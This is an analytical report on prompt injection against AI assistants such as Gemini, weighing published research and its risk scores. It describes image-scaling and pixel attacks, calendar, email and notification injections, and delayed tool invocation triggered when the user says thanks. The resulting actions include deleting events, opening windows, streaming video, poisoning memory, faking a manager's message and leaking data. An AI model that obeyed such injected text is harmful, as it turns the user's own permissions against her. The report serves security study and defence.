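In 2020 attacks mostly targeted programs that sort pictures into categories, so a successful attack made a program mislabel a picture, for example by calling a cat a dog. Konrad Rieck, who led the Braunschweig group, said in the university's announcement of the team's defence that August that nobody had reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). Language models that read pictures gave the method a new use, because the target picture could now contain a sentence.

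### What Trail of Bits showed

Trail of Bits made that change in 2025. Its researchers worked out how each product shrank pictures by sending it test patterns such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and then prepared pictures to match. In one design, they chose a picture with large dark areas and adjusted pixels there so that the background turned red on shrinking while the letters stayed black. They reported success on six systems, but with very different amounts of detail:

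| System | What Trail of Bits reported |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, a tool that developers run by typing commands on a computer | A video in which private calendar data goes to the attacker by email |
| Vertex AI Studio, Google's website for developers | An illustrated injection, while the page still displays the harmless large picture |
| Genspark, another company's AI agent | An illustrated injection |
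| Gemini's web interface | Success, without a description of the result |
| Gemini's programming interface, through a separate command-line program | Success, without a description of the result |
| Google Assistant on an Android phone | Success, without a description of the result |

The calendar theft happened only in Gemini CLI. The user gave the tool a picture that looked harmless, and the tool offered no preview of the shrunken version. The hidden sentence led the model to use Zapier, a service that links apps, to read data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker.

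This attack required the user to have connected Zapier to Gemini CLI with the setting "trust=True", which approves every call to Zapier's tools without asking her. Trail of Bits describes this as the default configuration for the Zapier connection, so a user could end up with it without choosing it. But she would first have had to install the connection and give it access to her calendar. If Gemini CLI had asked for her approval, she could have noticed that her question about a picture was about to trigger an email.

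The phone result is best read as evidence that hidden text can reach Google Assistant's model and affect it. It does not establish that a picture can extract calendar data from someone using the Assistant on a phone. The company does not report that the Assistant called a tool or that any data left the phone, and it names neither the phone nor the version of the Assistant. *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a later talk at Black Hat Europe (2025), lists Google Assistant in its abstract among the systems on which such pictures triggered "unauthorized tool execution". The abstract is weak support for such a large claim, because it doesn't name a tool or describe what happened.

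Neither Trail of Bits' post nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a response from Google. Trail of Bits suspects that phones could be more exposed than computers because phone software more often forces images to a fixed size and more readily offers weak scaling methods, but it presents this as a question for future research.

### How reliable is the trick?

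Two later studies measured how often this works, with very different results. *Chameleon* (Zeeshan and Satti, 2025) reports a success rate of 84.5% against Gemini 2.5 Flash across several scaling factors, using software that sends a picture, checks the model's response, adjusts the pixels and tries again. Pictures that weren't adapted this way succeeded 32.1% of the time on average. An attacker can practise like this on a model he has access to, but he can't see how a stranger's phone responds to each attempt. The lower figure may be closer to what he could expect from a single picture sent without that feedback.

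In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to draw woven cloth, foliage or striped shadows whose light and dark areas followed the shapes of letters. At 512 × 512 pixels the texture dominates, but in a very small version the letters become visible. The researchers combined 30 instructions with 10 scenes to make 300 pictures, which they finalized before showing them to any of the models under test. A picture counted as a success if the model reported the instruction in the small version but not at full size.

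| Size after shrinking | Average success over four models |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.60% |

At the smallest size, 64 × 64 pixels, the four models' results were close, from 54.33% for Gemini 3 Flash to 62.67% for Qwen3.5-Plus. That is about the size of an app icon, and Zhao and colleagues call it a stress test. The effect almost disappears at 224 × 224, and even the image classifiers of the 2010s commonly took pictures at least that large.

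These figures also measure only whether the model could read the text, since the researchers asked it directly what words it could see. When they gave an agent a task on web pages containing the pictures, it acted on the hidden instruction in about 4% of cases. The researchers don't claim that people can't see the letters, and someone holding the phone at arm's length might well make them out.

### Pixel changes that contain no words

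An attacker can also steer a model with a picture that contains no text at any size. He changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, choosing the changes so that the values the vision encoder produces make a particular model output more likely. If he has a copy of the model, he can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of that output, adjust every pixel slightly to raise it, and repeat.

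Lukas Aichberger and colleagues hid instructions in images to control AI agents that operate a computer. Scientific American reported that a user might see a picture of a favourite celebrity where the agent would receive a command to share the user's personal data. United Nations University describes another picture from this work that made the agent open Microsoft's Edge browser on a desktop computer and go to a malicious site. Neither account mentions a test on a phone assistant.

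The main obstacle for an attacker is getting access to the model. Aichberger told Scientific American that his team needed access to the language model inside the agent, and that with it they could design an attack that worked on several open-source models. Agents built on those models are therefore the most exposed. Google doesn't publish the models behind Gemini. Apple's on-device models are easier to reach, since a determined attacker could buy an iPhone and try to extract one, though that would take far more skill than writing a calendar invitation. Nassi and colleagues found a belief in the security industry that attacks on AI require expertise and inside access, which is fairly accurate for this kind of image.

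### Remedies for pictures

To prevent the downscaling attack, Trail of Bits would prefer that systems not downscale images at all. A system would limit the dimensions of the images it accepts and pass them to the model unchanged, so that the user and the model get the same pixels. This suits a website with an upload form better than a phone, because any limit low enough to save much computation would exclude photos from the phone's own camera. Users would soon abandon an assistant that refused their photos. The assistant could instead cut a large photo into pieces and process each at full resolution, but this would take more computation.

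If the system must shrink pictures, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version the model will receive. This preview should expose most hidden text if the user submits the picture and looks at the preview. It helps little with pictures the assistant fetches on its own, and an agent that takes a screenshot at every step would produce more previews than anyone would check. A preview also can't expose pixel changes that contain no words.

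Smoothing requires no action from the user. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) lists area scaling, the averaging method in the example above, as one way to prevent the attack, and common image libraries already include it. Quiring and colleagues also developed a defence that cleans only the pixels a scaling method relies on. They concluded that it stopped every variant of the attack, including attempts by an attacker who knew about the defence.

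That conclusion applies to the scaling step alone. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found most scaling defences ineffective against an attacker who targets the scaling method and the model behind it together. Smoothing also does little against Zhao and colleagues' pictures, where the letters lie in broad areas of light and dark that survive averaging. They tested five general-purpose picture transformations and found that these gave little protection. Trail of Bits advises against relying on whichever scaling method looks safest, because the attack isn't limited to the methods it tried. Smoothing is still worth using because it takes little effort and stops the easiest version of the attack.

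Zhao and colleagues propose a detector, ScaleGuard, that checks whether a picture keeps the same meaning at different sizes. It reduced their attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and from 42.5% to 15.0% when they had revised the pictures once to account for the detector. It rejected none of the harmless pictures they used for comparison. One round of revision is a mild test, because a real attacker can keep trying.

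All of these measures leave legible text untouched, and filtering screenshots by appearance doesn't solve that problem. Guo and colleagues asked a vision model whether each of their screenshots looked like an authentic, unmodified app. It caught 58.7% of the altered ones but also flagged 36.5% of the genuine ones, which would make a phone agent almost unusable. How realistic a fake looked had almost no correlation with how well it worked (−0.03), so a stricter check on appearance would not identify the dangerous pictures. In a real attack there may be nothing to detect, because the app itself displays the attacker's review in its normal typeface. Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be limiting what text in a picture can trigger, so that no sensitive tool call runs unless the user explicitly confirms it.

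## What has an assistant done after reading such instructions?

Nassi and colleagues got Gemini to read out abuse, delete an appointment, open an apartment's windows and stream video of its user to a Zoom meeting. They group these and other outcomes into 14 scenarios in five classes, according to what the injected instruction affects. It can change the assistant's answers in the current conversation, plant something in saved memory, misuse the tools of the agent that fetched the invitation, trigger a different agent, or launch another app on the phone. All five classes of attack begin when the instruction enters the assistant's context during a routine request.

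The researchers describe working demonstrations of eleven scenarios. They extrapolate from these to argue that phishing and a self-spreading worm are also possible. The remaining scenario, false information in the assistant's saved memory, comes from someone else's earlier work.

### Answers written by the attacker

Short-term context poisoning lasts for one conversation and, on its own, changes only what the assistant tells the user. In one demonstration, the user asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, and it read out a fake diagnosis from a doctor, followed by abuse that wished the user dead. Nassi and colleagues rate the harm as moderate because it is psychological. The harm would depend a good deal on the listener, since someone waiting for test results might believe the diagnosis.

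Another invitation made the assistant advertise a project on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website. The user asked about her meetings and thanked the assistant for the answer, and it then recommended investing in the project and linked to the project's page. The injected instruction was to include the recommendation in every later reply, so the advertising could have continued until the conversation ended.

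The researchers extend this scenario to phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or card numbers, usually on a fake website. The link in the demonstration went to a real Kickstarter page, but they point out that an attacker could have linked to their own page instead. They expect people to fall for it because users trust Google's assistant more than they trust a text message or an email, and because the attacker could have Gemini itself ask for the details. That is plausible, but they describe no test in which a person entered anything. Their experiment could hardly have tested this, because they ran it on their own accounts and knew where the link came from.

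### A lie in saved memory

Poisoned answers stop when the conversation ends, but a false entry in Saved Info, where Gemini stores facts about its user, carries over into the next one. The researchers' example of long-term memory poisoning is a saved instruction to promote a particular investment whenever possible. They did not include a demonstration because Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had already poisoned the memory of Gemini's web version.

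In a test described in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarize it. An instruction in the document led Gemini to end the summary by offering to tell him more about Einstein. When he accepted, Gemini saved several false claims about Rehberger, including that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

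At the time, Gemini saved memories only for paying subscribers, and each time it saved one it displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts. Rehberger reported the problem in December 2024. Google rated its likelihood and impact as low, although he argued that the effect on a single user could still be significant.

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that the 2025 study's attempts to write to saved memory failed, but that one of the study's researchers later succeeded through phone notifications. It also reports that Google confirmed a fix in November 2025. The failures are evidence that Gemini guarded its memory more strictly than its other tools. They also mean that Rehberger's result with an uploaded document doesn't show that a calendar invitation could have done the same in early 2025.

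### Why an ordinary reply sets off the action

Rehberger had found that Gemini generally would not call certain sensitive tools while it was processing untrusted data. His document therefore placed a conditional instruction in the conversation, telling Gemini to save information when the user gave a reply they were likely to give. When the reply came, Gemini treated the action as something the user had asked for. He calls this delayed tool invocation, and he had reported it to Google more than a year before the memory attack.

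Nassi and colleagues used the same delay in most of their demonstrations, usually making the assistant wait until the user thanked it. Many people thank an assistant out of habit, so the attacker loses little by waiting. The delay also hides the cause, because a user whose lights come on after she says "thanks" has no obvious reason to suspect a calendar entry.

The delayed action doesn't happen in that conversation unless the user says something after reading the answer. In the demonstrations that opened other apps, Gemini had already included the poisoned title in its answer, so a user who read the whole answer could have seen that something was wrong with one of her events.

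### Deleted and invented appointments

In tool misuse attacks, the agent that fetched the attacker's text then uses its own tools against the user. The Calendar agent can delete events as well as list them. In the demonstration on Gemini's web version, the user asked for the week's events and thanked Gemini, which then deleted one of her other appointments at random. The researchers also made Gemini add events she hadn't asked for.

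They rate the harm as minor because she can easily restore a deleted meeting. But she first has to notice that it's gone, and a missing entry is easy to overlook on a busy calendar. They also accept, in the same passage, that she might miss a meeting or turn up to one that doesn't exist. "Minor" seems too low a rating if the meeting is a job interview or a hospital appointment.

### Windows, a boiler and the lights

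In what the researchers call automatic agent invocation, an attack that begins with the Calendar agent ends with a different one. The poisoned title caused the orchestrator to start the Google Home agent, which controls connected devices. After the user thanked it for reading out her events, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights, depending on which invitation she had received.

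These demonstrations used Gemini's mobile app. Nassi and colleagues list Android as a condition for attacks that launch other apps, but not for these. For the lights demonstration, the invitation text in their paper and on their website contains an instruction to open a window. This looks like a copying mistake, so the remaining evidence for that demonstration is their video.

The researchers rate the harm from the lights and the boiler as moderate, and note that a boiler could run for hours or days before someone who is away finds out. They rate open windows as severe because a burglar could get in. They rate the loss of privacy higher still, as critical, because someone outside could photograph the user at home. Both of these last two risks are lower for a user who lives on the tenth floor.

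The demonstration showed that a calendar event's title could lead to a physical action. Opening windows this way requires motorised windows connected to Google Home, which few homes have. Lights, heating and locks are more common targets, although the researchers don't report opening a lock.

### Other apps on an Android phone

In automatic app invocation, the injected instruction leads Gemini to open another app, such as the web browser or Zoom. The researchers say this works only on Android, where the Utilities agent can launch other apps. Six of the 14 scenarios belong to this class.

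Opening a web page was enough for two of the attacks. A device that requests a page reveals its IP address, the number used to send the reply back, and the page's owner can use that address to estimate where the device is. The researchers' privacy scale classes this kind of location as accurate to a neighbourhood or town. They report that the same visit also started a file download, but they don't claim that the phone opened or installed the file.

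The Zoom attack made the phone join a meeting the attacker had set up and stream live video of the user. The attack used the camera access the user had already given Zoom. Somebody looking at the phone would notice Zoom open, but by then the attacker might have seen the room.

The researchers extracted private data by putting it in a web address. An address can contain extra text after the site's name, and the site's owner can log the whole address each time a browser requests it. The calendar attack used two invitations. One made Gemini write an address that included the titles of the user's events, and the other made Gemini open that address after the user thanked it. The attacker's server received the titles of six test meetings.

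The researchers also repeated the Zoom attack with an instruction in an email's subject line instead of an invitation, and stole email data the same way. In the data theft, the address contained the subject of one message the user had received. They rate this as critical, the level their scale assigns to the theft of emails or passwords. Stealing a single subject line seems closer to stealing a meeting title, which they rate as severe, though a subject line can be sensitive.

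Nassi and colleagues suggest, but haven't demonstrated, that an attack of this kind could become a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself from one victim to the next. The attack could collect email addresses from the user's messages and send them to the attacker's server, which would then mail the same injected instruction to each of those people. Cohen, Nassi and Ron Bitton had earlier built a worm that spread between AI applications. For Gemini, Nassi and colleagues showed the theft of a subject line but not of a list of contacts, and they report no message that went on to infect a second account.

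### Private meetings in a new event

In January 2026, the security company Miggo published an attack on Gemini that got data out without opening a browser. It used the description of a calendar event, and everything after that happened inside Google Calendar. The Hacker News quotes the report by Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, and describes the steps:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with the injected instruction in the event's description.
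2. The user asks Gemini an ordinary question about her schedule, such as whether she has any meetings on Tuesday.
3. Gemini reads her events, including the attacker's, and writes a summary of all her meetings for a particular day.
4. It creates a new event and puts the summary in the description.
5. It gives her a harmless answer.

In Miggo's test, Gemini told the user that the time in question was free, according to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026). Gemini's summary included private meetings, whose details Google Calendar should have hidden from the attacker.

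Miggo says the attacker could see the new event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", but doesn't estimate how many calendars that covers. Companies often let employees see one another's calendars, and anyone with that access could see a new event that has no privacy setting of its own. Someone who doesn't share their calendar should be much safer from this version of the attack, unless the attacker can get Gemini to add him to the event as a guest, which the reports don't mention.

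The user still had to ask about her schedule, so Eliyahu overstates the case in reporting that the theft took place "without any direct user interaction". However, the reports describe no second message like the one most of the 2025 demonstrations required, and the harmless answer removed a clue that the earlier attacks had left visible. The new event probably stayed on her calendar, where she could have found it later.

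This is tool misuse as Nassi and colleagues define it, because the Calendar agent's own tools both read the data and wrote it somewhere else. Their example of tool misuse was a deleted appointment, which did minor harm. Miggo used the same set of tools to steal private meeting data, which Nassi and colleagues' scale rates as severe. Tools that can write where other people can read are therefore more dangerous than the 2025 examples suggest.

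Each step was also something a user might reasonably ask for, such as summarizing their day or creating an event. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo as saying that the text was plausible as a user's request and harmful only because of what Gemini could do with it. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it before Miggo published.

### How the study scores the risk

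Nassi and colleagues score each scenario for harm and likelihood, then look up the combination in a matrix. They rate harm from negligible to critical in four areas (money, disruption, safety and privacy) and use the worst rating. For example, a financial loss under $100 is minor, and one above $10,000 is critical.

The likelihood score is the average of the six factors, from equipment to user interaction. Almost every scenario gets the same 15 points as the calendar attack, for an average of 2.5, or "very likely". Phishing is the exception, because the victim has to do a lot for it to work, such as typing in her card details. It scores 0 instead of 2 for user interaction, which lowers its average to 13/6, or about 2.17, rated "likely".

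The researchers' matrix then gives the risk:

| Likelihood | Negligible harm | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely (2.4 to 3.0) | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| Likely (1.8 to below 2.4) | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| Moderately likely (1.2 to below 1.8) | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (0.6 to below 1.2) | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
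| Very unlikely (below 0.6) | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

Applied to the 14 scenarios, it produces these results:

| Scenario | Basis in the study | Android only? | Harm | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive answer | Demonstrated | No | Moderate | High |
| Spam | Demonstrated | No | Minor | Medium |
| Phishing | Argued | No | Critical | Very high |
| Disinformation in saved memory | Cited from Rehberger | No | Negligible | Low |
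| Deleting or adding events | Demonstrated | No | Minor | Medium |
| Opening windows | Demonstrated | No | Critical | Critical |
| Switching on the boiler | Demonstrated | No | Moderate | High |
| Switching on the lights | Demonstrated | No | Moderate | High |
| Starting a file download | Demonstrated | Yes | Minor | Medium |
| Locating the user | Demonstrated | Yes | Moderate | High |
| Streaming video through Zoom | Demonstrated | Yes | Critical | Critical |
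| Stealing meeting titles | Demonstrated | Yes | Severe | Very high |
| Stealing email data | Demonstrated | Yes | Critical | Critical |
| Worm | Argued | Yes | Critical | Critical |

All of these ratings are the authors' judgements, and some could easily have been different. They rate the harm from disinformation as minor in the body of the paper but as negligible in the summary table. A rating of "minor" would make its risk medium instead of low. The scale also doesn't measure how long a harm lasts, which is the main reason to worry about saved memory.

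Because the likelihood score is an average, a high rating on one factor can make up for a low rating on another, even though an attack needs all its conditions to hold. The score also doesn't account for what the victim owns. The window attack gets 2.5 whether or not the victim has a window that Google Home can open, and the Zoom attack gets 2.5 even if the victim has an iPhone.

### Where the 73% comes from

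The researchers' headline finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but their text lists four critical risks, two very high, four high, three medium and one low. That puts 10 of 14, or 71%, at high or above.

A count of 15 would explain the difference. The paper's summary table has two versions of the Zoom attack, one starting with an invitation and one with an email. Both are critical, so counting them separately gives 11 of 15, or 73%. The paper doesn't state that the figure was calculated this way.

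A difference of two percentage points hardly matters, and the result holds under some larger changes. Without the three scenarios that the researchers didn't demonstrate, 8 of the remaining 11 are high or above, which is also 73%. The result doesn't depend on the top likelihood score either. If every attack were merely "likely", the critical risks would become very high and the very high risk for stolen meetings would become high, but the same ten scenarios would still be high or above. An ordinary attack would have to lose five of its 15 points before its likelihood dropped to "moderately likely". If all 14 scenarios were at that level, the share would fall to 6 of 14, or 43%.

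The percentage is more sensitive to how the researchers divided up the scenarios. Windows, boiler and lights count as three scenarios, though the path through Gemini is the same for each. Counting them as one scenario with critical harm would bring the total to 8 of 12, or 67%. Adding ten more kinds of spam could push the percentage far lower without making Gemini any safer. The percentage describes a list of outcomes that the researchers chose, and it doesn't measure the share of attacks that succeed or of users who are in danger.

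### What the proposed protections do to the score

Nassi and colleagues then scored the same threats again, on the assumption that the assistant has a combination of protections they propose, including checks on what agents take in and put out, and user confirmation for operations that involve outside data. They expect that an attacker would then need a cluster of graphics processors, deep expertise in AI, detailed knowledge of the protections and several months of preparation. The window of opportunity and the user's part stay as they were:

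(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7/6 ≈ 1.17

The score falls just within the 1.2 limit for "unlikely." With that rating, critical and severe harms carry a medium risk, and all other harms carry a low or very low risk. The researchers therefore claim that protections could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

One more point on any of the six factors would raise the average to 8/6, or about 1.33, which is "moderately likely". Critical and severe harms would then move from medium to high risk. The Zoom attack, the windows, the stolen emails, the stolen meetings and the worm would all be high risk again. Phishing would stay at medium if it kept its own rating of 0 for user interaction, because its average would rise only from 0.83 to 1.

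An attacker could gain that point by needing three weeks instead of several months, or by needing only a single server. The new ratings are forecasts, because the researchers did not build a protected assistant and try to break it. Two of the measures in their combination, private contexts for agents and a ban on agents starting one another, were already present in some form in the version of Gemini they attacked, so most of the expected improvement must come from the others. Google has since added a different set of protections, which these scores do not measure.

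### Demonstrations without a success rate

The researchers ran the attacks on Google's released products and filmed them, but Google's response to the study, which they printed at its request, calls the techniques "theoretical". That word is defensible only in the narrow sense that every victim was one of the researchers and nobody outside the study was harmed. The longer version of the response also credits the researchers with helping Google "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

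The study describes attacks that worked but doesn't report how many times each was attempted or failed. A video of one success could come from a model that follows the injected instructions nine times in ten or from one that follows them once in fifty. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks such attacks into stages, uses *Invitation Is All You Need!* as a case study and notes that activation when the user asks about her calendar "isn't guaranteed".

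A low rate would not make the attack harmless, because the event stays on the calendar after a failed attempt. *The Promptware Kill Chain* classes this as persistence that depends on retrieval, meaning that the attacker gets another chance whenever the assistant fetches the event again. If the model obeys with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it obeys at least once in *n* attempts is

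1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the attack worked 5% of the time, ten questions about the calendar would give the attacker a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. At 20%, the chance would be 89%. The real figures are probably lower, because a model that doesn't follow the instructions in an event's title once is likely not to follow them the next time, and because the user may delete the event or its date may pass. Without data on failures, nobody outside Google can tell which rate was closer to Gemini's in early 2025.

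## Why does each connected source of data widen the attack surface?

A system's attack surface is all the points where an attacker can try to put something into it or get something out of it. The damage an injected instruction can do depends on what the user has linked to the assistant. The invitation that got Gemini to open a window in 2025 could not have done so for a user who hadn't connected her home to Gemini, even if the model had followed every word.

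A new connection can enlarge that surface in three ways. It may give strangers another place to write text that the assistant will read, it may bring more private data within reach, and it may add tools. Connections differ a good deal in which of these they do:

| Connection | Can a stranger write there? | Private data within reach | Actions it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Yes, by sending an invitation | Meetings, guests, places | Create, change and delete events |
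| Email | Yes, by sending a message | Letters, receipts, password resets | Draft messages |
| Notifications | Yes, through most messaging apps | Recent messages and their senders | Reply to messages |
| Photo library | Sometimes, if the user saves other people's pictures | Family photos, photographed documents | Edit and share photos |
| Web pages | Yes | Little | Open a web address |
| Home devices | Rarely | Hints about whether anyone is home | Control lights, heating and locks |

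Email does all three. Home devices hold few secrets and mainly add actions the assistant can take, so a user who thinks only about privacy may see no risk in connecting her lights and windows. But an attacker could then use a malicious calendar invitation to operate them.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, described three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data. Willison is the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". His three are:

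- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker controls
- a way to send data out, which he also calls exfiltration

Stealing data through the assistant requires untrusted content to deliver the attacker's instruction, private data worth taking, and a way to send that data out of the user's account. A maker can therefore block this kind of theft by removing any one of the three.

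On a phone, private data and untrusted content are hard to separate because the same source often supplies both. A calendar holds the user's private meetings alongside invitations from other people, and an inbox is a similar mixture. The remaining defence is to stop data from leaving, which Willison observes is how makers have usually fixed such flaws. But he also considers the possible exits almost limitless. A tool can leak data by requesting a web page, loading an image or giving the user a link to click. Miggo's attack on Gemini leaked data through a new calendar event that other people could see, so blocking every suspicious web address would not have stopped it.

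Apple postponed its more personal version of Siri in March 2025. *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (Willison, 2025) called private data, tools and messages from strangers "the worst possible combination" for prompt injection. Willison had an unconfirmed hunch that security had something to do with the delay; Apple had told journalists only that the work was taking longer than expected. Siri AI, announced in 2026, combines all three.

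The trifecta describes data theft, but some of the harms in the Gemini study did not involve stealing data. To delete an appointment or open a window, an attacker needs somewhere to write text the assistant will read and a tool that deletes events or controls the window. Neither attack requires data to leave the account, so blocking every way to send data out would not have prevented them.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases by widening the third capability to include changing state, which means altering anything, such as a file, an appointment or a lock. Under the rule, an agent may have any two of three properties in a session, but it should not run unsupervised if it handles untrusted input, has access to private data or sensitive systems, and can change state or communicate externally. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (simonw, 2025) welcomed the change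 because the trifecta had left out attacks that do damage without stealing data.

The new rule also had a gap, which simonw soon found. Meta's diagram marked as safe an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state, but he objected that such an agent can do harm even without access to private data. The window example seems to prove him right. Meta could reply that a window is a "sensitive system", which would give the agent all three properties. The rule holds under that reading, but almost every tool on a phone then counts as sensitive.

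### Counting the pairs

The same connection matters more on a phone whose assistant has more tools. Suppose an assistant reads only the calendar and has two tools, one to create events and one to delete them. An instruction in the calendar could target either tool, which makes 1 × 2 = 2 source-to-action pairs.

Now suppose the assistant has six sources: calendar, email, notifications, photos, shared files and web pages. It also has eight tools, which create events, delete events, set timers, save facts to memory, control lights, open windows, reply to messages and open web addresses. An attacker could use an instruction in any source to target any tool, so there are 6 × 8 = 48 pairs of source and tool.

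An assistant with *s* sources and *t* tools has *s* × *t* source-tool pairs, so each new source adds *t* pairs. A new source would add eight pairs to the second assistant but only two to the first. A new tool would add six pairs to the second assistant and one to the first.

The multiplication assumes that everything shares one context, so that text from any source can influence a call to any tool. Gemini came close to this in early 2025, because every agent's output went to the orchestrator. To lower the count, a designer has to keep a source's text away from the model that controls the tools, or divide the sources and tools into groups that never mix:

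| Arrangement | Calculation | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one context | 6 × 8 | 48 |
| Two separate groups, each with three sources and four tools | 2 × (3 × 4) | 24 |
| Six separate groups, each with one source and its own share of the eight tools | 8 × 1 | 8 |

In the last arrangement, only one source can reach any given tool. The assistant can also no longer copy a date from an email into the calendar unless something transfers the date between them, and that connection could also transfer an instruction.

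Theft adds a third factor, the private data to be stolen. Suppose five of the six sources, all but web pages, hold private data, and two of the eight tools can send it out, by replying to a message or opening a web address. There are then 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 combinations of entry point, private store and exit. Removing those two tools eliminates all 60 combinations but leaves 6 × 6 = 36 source-to-action pairs, including every route to the windows. If other people can see the user's new events, the tool that creates events is also an exit, which brings back 6 × 5 × 1 = 30 routes for theft.

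Each pair is only a possible attack. The model might not follow the instruction, the maker might require the user's confirmation, or the result might be trivial, such as a web page that sets a timer. Nassi and colleagues demonstrated only a few pairs, most of them starting from the calendar. An assistant with 48 pairs does not carry 24 times the risk of one with two, because some pairs are much more likely to be exploited, or would do much more harm, than others. The count is most useful for comparing the same assistant before and after a change.

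### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file of its own, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to that file's directory.

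The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the company, and could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that holds authority and is induced to use it on behalf of someone who lacks it.

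An assistant that reads an invitation is in a similar position. The sender may propose a meeting but may not delete the user's other meetings or open her windows. The assistant can do both because it works with her permissions. If the invitation's title gets the orchestrator to delete an appointment, the calendar software receives a valid request from the user's own assistant, and every permission check passes.

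Hardy also noticed that the code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, and became dangerous only when the company later gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. To spot the danger, someone would have had to recheck every case where the compiler wrote a file. The same danger can arise when a user connects her windows to an assistant that already reads her calendar, even if neither feature contains a mistake. She is unlikely to think about calendar invitations while setting up a window.

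Tymshare first tried letting the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output with the customer's token and statistics with the company's, and a customer who knew only the billing file's name would have no token for it.

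This works because the compiler's code keeps the two jobs apart, which a language model's context doesn't do. David C, a technical director at the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, therefore argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy but that a language model is "inherently confusable". He advises developers to assume that an attacker may gain use of any tool the model can call, and to judge the possible damage on that basis.

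He also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that had read a stranger's invitation could do no more than the stranger could, so it could not open the windows. Applied strictly, though, the rule would also stop an assistant from filling a user's shopping cart after reading a course syllabus in her email, because the lecturer who wrote the syllabus has no access to the cart.

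### One connection, many apps

On Android, Gemini's Utilities feature can read notifications aloud and reply to them. In research published on 3 June 2026, SafeBreach's Or Yair, who also co-wrote the calendar study, showed that this one feature let text from almost any messaging app reach the assistant. An attacker only had to send a message that produced a notification, and the user then had to ask Gemini to read their notifications. The attack did not require a malicious app on the victim's phone (The Hacker News, 2026).

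A user who had never linked Slack or Signal to Gemini could therefore still expose it to text from both. The count of 48 treats notifications as one source, but SafeBreach names six channels: SMS, WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and Messenger. If each is counted separately, the assistant has 11 sources and 88 pairs, even though the user granted only one permission.

Messages give an attacker many more places to write than a calendar does, and many people receive more messages in a day than invitations in a month. SafeBreach calls the resulting attack surface "effectively infinite", which overstates it, because the attacker still needs a phone number or an account that can reach the victim, and some apps hold back messages from strangers.

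Google had tightened its checks after the calendar study, and Yair defeated them. His attacks then produced almost all the kinds of harm the earlier study had found, from false answers to opened windows and live video through Zoom. They also did three things that study had not shown:

- invented messages from people the user knew
- saved a false fact about the user in Gemini's memory
- scheduled a task that would repeat every day

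Yair reported the findings to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that it had stopped the reported attacks by improving its content classifier, a separate model that looks for injected instructions in incoming data. Jungco (2026) reports in *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* that the fix was on Google's servers, so users did not have to install anything.

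The attacks had been out of date for more than six months by the time the public read about them. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used them outside the research. As with the calendar study, SafeBreach published videos of successful attacks without saying how often each one worked. The findings show what Gemini could do in the summer of 2025, and that a new data source can make harms possible again after a maker thought it had dealt with them in an old one.

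### A message from the boss

People expect notifications to come from other people, often people they know. In one demonstration, Gemini falsely told the user that his manager had sent a WhatsApp message asking him to upload research documents to a Google Drive folder. In another version, the attacker didn't need to know any of the victim's contacts, because Gemini attributed the false message to a real person whose notification was already on the phone.

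This weakens the protection gained by blocking the assistant's ways of sending data out, because the assistant may be able to convince the user to send the documents herself. Removing one part of the trifecta stops the assistant from stealing data but not from deceiving the user in this way. Meta explicitly excludes misinformation in an agent's answers from its rule as a less serious outcome, but a believable fake request from a manager could cost a company as much as a direct theft.

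SafeBreach expects victims to be "highly likely" to comply and suggests that attackers could target millions of people. The demonstrations don't test either claim, and someone who knows her manager well might find the false message odd. The concern about trust is still reasonable, because the message carries a familiar name and comes through an assistant that has read the user's messages correctly many times before.

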